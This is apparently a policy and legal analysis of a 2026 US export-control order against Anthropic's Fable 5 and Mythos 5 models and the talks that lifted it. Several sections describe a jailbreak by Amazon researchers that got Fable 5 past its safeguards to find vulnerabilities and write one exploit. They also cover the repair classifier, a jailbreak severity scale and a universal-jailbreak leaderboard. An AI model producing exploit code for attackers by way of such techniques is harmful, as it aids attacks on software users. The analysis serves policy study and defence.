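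Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about the decision in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked when officials had first raised a concern and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria for lifting the controls.

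### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on Anthropic's servers and returns an answer, but its weights stay on those servers. Rozenshtein distinguished three things that Commerce might be trying to control: the weights, the content the model produces, and access to the running model.

Export law fits model weights best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would restrict foreign employees who have access to the files and affect almost no users.

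Access to the model fits the export rules least well. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.15 (2016), a "release" happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or exchanges technology or source code orally or in writing. A customer sees neither the weights nor Anthropic's code. The Harvard Law Review essay noted that, according to BIS's 2016 explanation, potential access to technology alone isn't a release. Mayer Brown also cited three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which say that remote use of cloud software isn't an export when the provider transfers no technology or source code. All three were still on the bureau's website at the end of June.

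In January, the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring foreign remote access under export law. Critics of the letter take this as a sign that BIS lacked the power. The bill is decent evidence but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write bills to settle doubts about existing law.

Commerce could reply that access amounts to a slow transfer of the model, because a rival can distill it by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own system on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay answered with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer executes. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though someone can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to source code. The analogy helps with foreign users inside the United States but less with users abroad,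 because the exclusion applies only to releases within the country, and sending a controlled program overseas is an export whether it is sent as source code or object code. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so it is a better reason to limit bulk use than to bar a person who asks only a few questions.

The government's best argument is probably that some of Fable 5's answers are controlled technology. If the model writes a working exploit for a foreign user, the text could count as information necessary to develop or use a controlled hacking tool, and a written exchange of technology fits the definition of a release. A summary of a lease wouldn't qualify, so to justify a ban on all access, Commerce would have to argue, as Rozenshtein explained, that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers. The legal dispute would then depend on how much the jailbreak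 unlocked. Lutnick's letter, however, covered the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

Anthropic also had a possible defence in § 734.7, which exempts widely disseminated software. But it is hard to argue both that Anthropic has disseminated the model to customers and that they never receive it because nothing controlled leaves the server. A lawyer could plead both, but the second argument is stronger.

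### Did the cited grounds support a worldwide ban?

Even if using a model is an export, the grounds in the letter must justify a ban on every foreign person. The military-intelligence rule covers about ten countries. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using these grounds against users everywhere.

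Commerce could defend a broad control by pointing to the word "diversion" in the rule. A Russian agency doesn't need a Russian account, since it can use a front company in a friendly country, and the rule covers the listed countries' agencies wherever they are. BIS can name risky buyers of a chip, but it can't pick out the risky ones among hundreds of millions of users. This argument is serious, but it applies equally well to almost any useful online software, so a court would want to know what its limits are.

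The emerging-technology ground has a different weakness. The Act's wording favours the critics, because its interim controls apply to technology that the government has already identified through the interagency process. The four House members asked whether Commerce had completed that process, including public notice, before it acted. Commerce might answer that an interim power is useless if a long procedure has to come first. That is reasonable as policy, and the Act does mention informing a single person as one way to use the power.

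Other laws would not obviously have worked better. The Harvard essay discussed the emergency powers behind US sanctions, which officials have used against some cloud services. Those powers cannot be used to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include Fable 5's answers. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead use a temporary classification, 0Y521, to publish technical thresholds for every developer, so that companies could see in advance what worries the government. BIS would still have to explain why remote use counts as an export.

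### The case for acting this way

The strongest argument in the government's favour is speed. Officials believed that a model with exceptional hacking abilities was on public sale with broken safeguards. If they were right, each day of rule-making would have given attackers another day to exploit the model, and a public notice would have drawn attention to the flaw. The letter took effect on a Friday evening, and officials could withdraw it just as quickly if they turned out to be wrong.

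The government had no statute written for frontier models. Congress wrote the 2018 Act in general terms partly because it couldn't list future technologies, and a model that finds and exploits software flaws is dual-use in the ordinary sense. Rozenshtein thought the facts were murky but still called the legal framework "facially plausible".

R Street, a Washington think tank, objected that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This seems wrong for a hosted model, whose developer controls every request. Anthropic cut off access worldwide in a few hours, which BIS could never do with chips already in a foreign warehouse. The objection is much stronger for open models once people have downloaded them.

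The government's secrecy is harder to defend than its speed. It made sense to keep the jailbreak from the public, but withholding the details from Anthropic, which had to repair the flaw, protected nobody. Officials could have sent a confidential technical annex with the letter. Frazier (2026) argues in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* that developers couldn't plan for export controls closing off a released model because they had little reason to expect it. Officials then added to the uncertainty by telling Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration, though neither the letter nor any public rule defines that level.

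A person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". The letter did not breach Executive Order 14409, which leaves export powers intact. But a company that declines the order's voluntary review now has to consider whether BIS might use export controls to stop its launch.

### What courts could do

Courts normally review federal agencies' decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act and can strike down those the agency hasn't reasonably explained. Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts export controls from those review provisions and from the usual duty to invite comments on new rules. The previous export statute had a similar exemption, and ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under it as "final and unreviewable".

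A challenger can still seek review by arguing that Lutnick exceeded the powers Congress gave him or violated the Constitution, but can't rely on the usual complaint that he gave inadequate reasons, which would have been the easiest to make about this letter. Commerce must hold a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, so Anthropic could in theory have kept the models running and fought the fine. But a wilful violation is also a crime, so any sensible lawyer would have advised against this.

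Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued over the letter in federal court in Washington on June 23. Anthropic itself did not sue. Legion's developers included Canadians working from Canada, who lost access to the model their product depended on. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that the models were informational materials. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block in the meantime.

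Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers noted on July 31 in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case therefore produced no judgment on whether the order was lawful. This could easily happen again, because an 18-day restriction can badly damage a business and still end before a court rules.

BIS does not appear to have filled the gap with a rule or guidance on remote access to models. Kessler said in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases, but in the bureau's online edition of the regulations, the latest changes to the definition of an export and the military-intelligence section still date from early 2025.

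## How the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were lifted

The Commerce Department lifted its controls with two letters, on June 26 and June 30, after two weeks of near-daily talks with Anthropic. The dispute began with a report from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider and one of its major investors.

### What Amazon's researchers found

According to Anthropic, the researchers used prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on the night of the order, gave a milder account. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known, and didn't mention exploit code.

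Officials apparently believed something more alarming. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the government saw the technique as a way to give Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. Other press accounts, which Mayer Brown summarised, mentioned previously unknown vulnerabilities and working exploits. Finding known flaws is less worrying, because a model may recognise them from its training data and defenders may already have patches. Mythos Preview had caused alarm in April because it could find unknown flaws in well-tested software.

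Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday, June 11, and shared its report, according to Axios. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. It isn't clear how much independent evidence those calls added. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) refers to reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If the other companies were passing on Amazon's finding, their calls added no independent evidence.

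Amazon has not explained why it went to the White House. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. At the July hearing, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler wouldn't confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concerns. Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, S&P Global reported. Any evaluation of Amazon's report must have been quick, because Anthropic received the letter less than a day after Amazon's call. Officials could also have drawn on the government's pre-launch tests, but those had not found a universal jailbreak.

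### Anthropic's retest

Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report and found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Those three could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, as could the other five models Anthropic listed: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.4.

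The company had already said in its June 12 statement that other public models found the vulnerabilities without any jailbreak. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could still have done everything Amazon had demonstrated, and could have switched to a Chinese model that Commerce had no power to turn off.

These results come from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its product back and didn't publish the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. But the basic result is probably right, because Amazon and the government both had the original report and could have exposed a false claim by running the same prompts on GPT-5.5 in an afternoon.

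Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She thought the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask, and the model had answered as it should. Moussouris then took a side in the dispute, joining 75 other security specialists in signing an open letter on June 15 that asked Secretary Lutnick to lift the controls, according to BitsMinds. But she had read the report, unlike most people arguing about it.

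The retest compared models only on the flaws Amazon used, which were easy. Because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the same prompts might have found flaws in harder code that Opus 4.8 would miss. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but described no test on harder code. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none of them passed the bar set by Mythos. By that reasoning, a gap in Fable 5's filters is worrying even if the first output to get through is harmless.

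Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated. The source said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic had spent that Friday explaining why the finding was minor. It had a good case on the technical evidence, but officials wanted the model offline while they investigated.

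### Two weeks of talks

Chief executive Dario Amodei had spoken with officials on June 12, in calls that *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) described as tense. He then stepped back. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Tom Brown, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials, and people familiar with the talks said that Amodei's hands-off role helped reduce friction. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so the choice of negotiator mattered more than usual.

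Technical staff did much of the work. Freifeld reported that, according to a person close to Anthropic who spoke to Reuters, these staff had met officials virtually every day since the Friday the order was issued. An administration official said in the same report that senior technical staff were due at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. The Executive Brief's *White House and Anthropic pivot from export controls to AI security benchmarks* described weekend calls between Brown, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, followed by nearly a week of meetings in Washington.

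Besides discussing the jailbreak, the two sides worked on a policy framework for handling similar cases in future. This is why the letters that ended the dispute contain promises about models that didn't exist yet.

According to Wingrove and Metz, officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. The officials published no test for deciding when it had done so. A company that doesn't know how much will satisfy officials has a strong reason to offer whatever it can.

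### The new classifier

Anthropic's main technical concession was a new safety classifier trained to recognise and block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company wrote, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic gave no figure for reworded versions of it. If 1% of independent attempts got through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But those attempts would also produce dozens of blocked requests, a pattern that account monitoring should detect.

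When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's own retest, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, so an attacker who repeated Amazon's prompts after July 1 might have got much the same answer from the older model. The classifier reduces risk only where Fable 5 would have done better than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic denied that Amazon had found such a case. Unless the technique could have unlocked more than Amazon demonstrated, the classifier did more to reassure officials than to stop attackers.

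Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported Anthropic's warning that ordinary programmers would see some routine coding and debugging fall back to Opus 4.8 in the near term. Anthropic didn't publish a false-alarm rate. Its list of cyber uses, released a few days later, puts debugging and secure coding under "benign use", which the classifiers are not supposed to block at all.

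CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This assessment doesn't come from a CAISI report, and it is hard to interpret without the test results. Taken literally, it covers the old safeguards too, which would mean that the government's own testers thought highly of protections that Lutnick had treated as inadequate on June 12. It also wouldn't explain what had changed by June 30. Perhaps CAISI rated the new version higher and Anthropic summarised both ratings in one phrase.

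A later outside test supports the general claim. The nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, in fields that included cybersecurity. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from July 29, reports that the test found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of more than $14,200. It did find them for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after its return, so the result doesn't show how much the new classifier contributed. The test also looked for universal jailbreaks, whereas Amazon's was narrow by Anthropic's account.

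### The letters of June 26 and June 30

Lutnick's first letter restored access only to Mythos 5, and only for organisations listed in an annex. The annex listed more than 100, including major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in June, so many of them presumably still lacked access.

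Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the exemption covered foreign employees of both the listed organisations and Anthropic. The listed organisations therefore did not have to check anyone's nationality. According to the same article, Lutnick based the decision on an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach foreign military intelligence, and on "significant progress" in Anthropic's work with the government. All other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice", according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

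For four days, Mythos 5 was therefore available while Fable 5, which had more safeguards, was not. A foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 but formally still needed a licence for Fable 5. This makes more sense if officials mainly wanted to know who the users were than if they wanted to restrict the most dangerous model, because they could vet a list of 100 organisations but not the general public.

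The June 30 letter withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had taken steps "in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks, according to a New York Times report in Deccan Herald. The letter also listed three commitments by the company, which are quoted in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

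| Term | June 26 | June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | No licence needed for anyone |
| Fable 5 | Licence still required | No licence needed for anyone |
| Stated reason | "Significant progress" and appropriate safeguards for trusted partners | Steps taken with the government to address the risks |
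| Anthropic's undertakings | Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models | The same, extended to future models; detect and address security risks; report malicious activity |
| Powers that Commerce kept | Change the list at any time; adjust the licence requirement if circumstances change | Reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

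The last two rows matter most for later models. In the June 26 letter, Commerce reserved the right to act again if circumstances changed. By June 30 it had added a second ground for acting, that Anthropic might "fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's cooperation had been voluntary on June 9, but three weeks later the company could lose a product if it stopped cooperating.

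That threat is hard to assess because the undertakings are vague. A company that finds a jailbreak after a week could be said either to have failed to detect risks "proactively" or to have done what it promised. Spencer Fane noted that the letter sets no criteria for bringing the controls back and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. The added ground may change little, because "should circumstances change" is broad enough to cover almost anything, but it does show Anthropic what officials will be watching.

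Lutnick also posted on X that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is a fair description, since Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale only after the government agreed. But export law has no procedure for approving a model for sale to Americans, and Executive Order 14409, signed four weeks earlier, disclaims any preclearance requirement.

Government influence over Mythos 5 also outlasted the licence requirement. From June 30 Anthropic could legally have given the model to anyone the ordinary export rules allowed. Instead it restored access for the US organisations approved on June 26 and wrote that it was coordinating with the government to add other partners, including foreign ones. On July 1 ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) still described access as limited to a select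 group with federal approval. Anthropic had always meant to restrict Mythos 5, but before June 12 it chose the customers itself.

Officials still had concerns about frontier models when the controls ended. That day, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the models' abilities to "digital nuclear weapons", Daily Sabah reported.

### What Anthropic promised in public

Anthropic published four commitments on June 30, in more detail than the undertakings in Lutnick's letter:

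1. **Access before release.** For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, designated government partners get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. They can run their own tests before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
2. **Information about safeguards.** Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials, and share new safeguards for independent testing. It will also give the government its threat intelligence reports before publication and join the vulnerability clearinghouse set up under the June order.
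3. **Joint research.** The company will create teams for shared government priorities and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research.
4. **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for frontier models.

The commitment to share information covers two of the undertakings in Lutnick's letter, on addressing security risks and reporting malicious activity. Early access and the common standard correspond to his broad phrase "protocols and standards and releases". Joint research has no obvious counterpart in the letter. Anthropic may have offered it out of goodwill, or it may be part of unpublished terms.

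Anthropic kept considerable discretion. It promised early access and computing power without specifying how early or how much. The wording also leaves room to argue about which models "materially advance" the frontier and which jailbreaks are "significant". Most importantly, the four commitments do not oblige the company to delay a launch if government testers object. After June, though, launching over their objections would be risky.

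Anthropic wrote that the commitments reflected both new proposals and existing work going back nearly two years. Its 2024 agreement with the AI Safety Institute already included testing before release, and the government had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The clearest additions are the dedicated teams, the computing power and the advance copies of threat reports. These additions may have persuaded Commerce, but they did not make Fable 5 itself safer, because only the classifier changed the product.

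### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had disagreed for two weeks about how serious one jailbreak was, with no agreed way to measure it. Software security has for years used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives each flaw a number that organisations use to decide what to fix first. The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners had begun drafting applies the same idea to jailbreaks. On July 4, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company had published a draft of the scale.

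In the draft, Anthropic rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level:

- *Capability gain* measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
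- *Breadth* measures how many targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponisation* measures how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0.

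If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. In other cases, a reviewer may raise the provisional level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to block the technique, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrated the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious, assuming no other tool could. Today the same jailbreak, producing the same model behaviour, would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

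Amazon's finding shows where the scale would help and where it wouldn't:

| Axis | Evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Eight other models could reproduce the exploit demonstration, but nobody has published a test on harder flaws | Zero for what Amazon demonstrated; high if the technique unlocked Mythos-level abilities |
| Breadth | Several vulnerabilities, all found through similar requests | Above zero, probably low |
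| Ease of weaponisation | The prompts were ordinary, but the model wrote exploit code for only one flaw | Medium to high |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately, but defenders routinely ask similar questions | Probably high |

On Anthropic's evidence, the finding is CJS-0 and the last three rows don't count. If an official believes that the technique gave access to everything Mythos 5 can do, the capability gain could be 4, and the simplicity of the prompts makes the finding more serious. Anthropic repeatedly stressed that the technique was simple, which supported its case that the model had done nothing special but also meant that many attackers could find it. The company had also publicly described the gist of the technique on June 12.

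So the scale would have narrowed the argument to a testable question, though it would not have ended it. Amazon, Anthropic and CAISI could have taken code with flaws that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 consistently miss, and checked whether Amazon's prompts got Fable 5 to find them. The testing might have taken only a few days.

Anthropic's claim that the finding involved only routine defensive work also looks weaker under its own July definitions. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find counts as "low-risk dual use", which supports the claim, but exploit development counts as "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5 is supposed to block. The single exploit demonstration was therefore closer to a real safeguard failure than the vulnerability reports were, even if Haiku 4.5 could have written the same code.

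In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks of cyber safeguards, according to Kumari's *Explained*. The framework grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of the scoring system for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria overlap with Anthropic's, so the forum may have built on the company's draft.

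Developers may soon be able to compare jailbreaks on a common scale, but officials would still have to decide which score justifies taking a model off the market. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent on August 3, five senators asked the administration how it would distinguish isolated jailbreaks from fixable vulnerabilities and from capabilities that pose an unacceptable risk. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they use the threat of export controls to get a developer to change a model.

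## Whether cooperation explains the government's decisions

Secretary Lutnick's letters attributed the end of the controls to Anthropic's work with the government, but officials who reverse a drastic decision have good reason to prefer that explanation, because it implies that the decision worked. On the day the controls ended, Fox Business noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift them.

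At least four explanations are possible. Anthropic may have fixed the fault, or it may have persuaded officials by cooperating and making commitments. Officials may have concluded that Amazon's finding was minor after all. Political and commercial pressure may also have grown too strong. Several of these can be true at once, and the first two are hard to separate because Anthropic built its new classifier with the government.

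The government's decisions are hard to explain simply. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models even though the company had given the government access before launch. Mythos 5, which had its cyber safeguards removed, also came back four days before Fable 5, which was better protected.

### Cooperation before launch and on June 12

If early access protected a developer, Anthropic should have been safe, but the order came three days after launch.

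Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the way the company responded once the problem came up. Officials in the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House felt that Anthropic could have avoided export controls by engaging more deeply. On this view, the company's months of testing counted for little compared with its reaction to one day of phone calls. Several sources also said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the June 2 executive order.

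This version of the cooperation explanation fits the timeline fairly well, since the government issued the order after a quarrel and granted relief after two weeks of joint work. But the two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused anything. The official said the company had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix a fault.

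If officials gave no details with their 90-minute deadline, as Anthropic's side maintains, the company could hardly show that it was willing to fix the fault. But Anthropic probably knew more than this suggests. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, before officials heard about it on a call that Amazon's chief executive had already scheduled with the White House on another subject.

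It is also unclear how much Anthropic could still have influenced the decision by the time Lutnick called. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick phoned Amodei on June 12 at President Trump's direction, said the issue had to be resolved fast, and told him that a letter imposing export controls was coming. Amodei realised that the letter would force the models offline and called back that night, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If this account is right, Lutnick had already decided on the controls before the first of these calls, and only the earlier conversations that day could have prevented them.

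Part of the government may have wanted controls even sooner. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. This does not show that the administration as a whole wanted them, and a source close to Anthropic said officials had raised no objection to the launch. But it does suggest that Amazon's report and the bad phone calls strengthened a case that some officials were already making. If so, more courtesy on June 12 might have delayed or softened the order without removing the reason for it.

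### The dispute over who could use Mythos

That reason seems to have been partly about customers. Some weeks before the order, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more.

According to the Post, one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The company named in press accounts denied having such ties. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that officials had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company and that Anthropic quickly did so. The Post still reported that the longer list, and the South Korean company's inclusion on it, damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic.

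The dispute explains the treatment of Mythos 5 better than any of the four candidates does. Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's filters, but Mythos 5 had no cyber filters. The jailbreak therefore gave officials no new reason to restrict it, and a new classifier couldn't make it safer. If officials had lost confidence in Anthropic's choice of customers, that would explain why they restricted Mythos 5 too, and why they released it first, to organisations they had approved by name.

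A more innocent explanation for the original June 12 order is that officials in a hurry may have put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in one letter because they share an underlying model. That would not explain the June 26 decision, since officials had two weeks by then to consider each model separately.

The episode also gives some reason to doubt that cooperation benefits developers. Officials knew about the 50 extra organisations because Anthropic told them. A company that had not disclosed its customer list would have avoided this dispute, at least until the government learned of the additions some other way.

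### How much the repair counted

If the repair ended the controls on Fable 5, the controls should have lasted until a changed version satisfied the testers and then ended quickly. The US official's account to Axios fits this. The official said Anthropic's engineers arrived in Washington wanting to prove that they had already resolved everything and were only fine-tuning. CAISI and the NSA told them the changes weren't good enough, so Anthropic made more. The agency heads then approved the changes one after another.

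Axios reported during this process that, as of June 27, the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to approve Fable 5, although other agencies had decided it could safely return. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

The rejected first attempt is the best evidence that technical work mattered. Officials who wanted only promises, or a more respectful tone, would have had little reason to reject it. The account of the rejection comes from an unnamed official whose side benefits from looking rigorous, but Anthropic's behaviour supports it, because the company accepted a classifier that made its product worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that, days after the model returned, some users complained of more restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

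The repair was still small. It targeted one technique, and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, could do everything Amazon had demonstrated. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted early in the talks on guardrails that nobody could bypass. They later accepted a classifier that stops one known method in over 99% of cases. The officials' standard therefore changed along with the model, and the repair can't explain the change in the standard.

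### Whether officials changed their minds about the finding

Officials may have come to accept that Amazon's finding was minor, but only slowly. Anthropic made that argument on June 12, and officials were "unmoved" because they believed they had "proof" of a national security problem, according to the Politico account summarised by IAPP. University of Georgia's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*, a copy of a news report, describes talks that ended on June 15 with officials still convinced that users could disable some of the guardrails. By then, dozens of security specialists were publicly siding with Anthropic. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place for another 15 days.

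The terms on which the restrictions ended are also hard to reconcile with a change of mind. The government asked for further repairs, collected commitments about future models and kept the right to restrict the product again, which officials don't usually do once they have decided that an alarm was false.

A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible. According to Axios, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown took government specialists through how the models behave under stress. People who do this for two weeks probably learn that every model has jailbreaks and that some hardly matter. By June 18, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a way to judge when a jailbreak poses a serious danger, which they wouldn't need if every jailbreak did.

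Officials would have found it hard to admit to such a change after forcing a company to withdraw a model that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Their silence about whether the finding was minor is therefore weak evidence either way.

### Political and commercial pressure

The controls were unpopular. Developers had automated work stop mid-task, and companies rushed to substitute rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. This was embarrassing for an administration that wanted the world to use American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the strategy behind its export programme was evidently "no longer relevant" to decision makers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called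 Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch".

This pressure does not seem to have decided the matter, because the first relief did not come when complaints were loudest or go to the people complaining. Foreign governments made their case at the G7 summit in France on June 17, the same week the talks reached an impasse. The first relief came nine days later and went to American organisations. Foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 in July.

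The day before Mythos 5's partial return, the White House also asked OpenAI to hold back a new model. A government retreating from release restrictions under pressure would be unlikely to start another in the same week. The pressure more likely made officials want to settle soon and had less influence on the terms. One source told Axios that Washington held scores of meetings and brought in far more agencies than a single technical issue would normally require.

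Personal relations may have mattered more than the public complaints. Axios described "personality clashes and poor communication" leading up to the dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the first senior official to hear about the jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive, had earlier worked with the White House chief of staff to re-engage Anthropic. He and Lutnick reportedly helped calm the dispute. Trump had once called Anthropic a "radical-left, woke company", but according to TechSpot, he said of Amodei after the negotiations, "He responded very responsibly".

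Trump's remark could be evidence that cooperation mattered, as could an administration source's comment to Axios that Anthropic had "worked positively with the government". But officials tend to speak well of a company once they have a deal with it, so the warmer tone may be a result of the settlement. The role of Bessent and Lutnick is more informative, because a company with equally good engineers but no cabinet member who wanted to end the dispute might have waited longer.

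### How the government treated other models

Other developers provide a further check, though these cases differ in many ways besides cooperation.

| Model | Dealings with the government beforehand | Restriction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Safeguard testing before launch; disputed response to the June 12 calls | Formal licence requirement after launch | Controls lifted June 30 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (June update) | OpenAI had a testing agreement | None known | Released June 22 |
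| GPT-5.6 | Early previews; OpenAI accepted a limited release | Informal request before launch | Public launch July 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta had no testing agreement at the end of June | None known | Released July 9 |

GPT-5.5-Cyber is the hardest of these for the government to explain. OpenAI built it for security work, and it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). While Anthropic couldn't legally let a Canadian use Mythos 5 without a licence, OpenAI was expanding partnerships with organisations in Canada, Japan, Germany and several other countries.

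A gap of less than two points on one benchmark doesn't show that the models were equally dangerous. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, and in CAISI's tests the earlier Mythos Preview was well ahead of the ordinary GPT-5.5 at building exploits. Nobody had reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.5-Cyber, but nobody needed one to use Mythos 5 for hacking, so that difference can't explain why the government treated the two specialist models so differently. Hostility towards Anthropic could explain it, as could the quarrel over the company's customer list.

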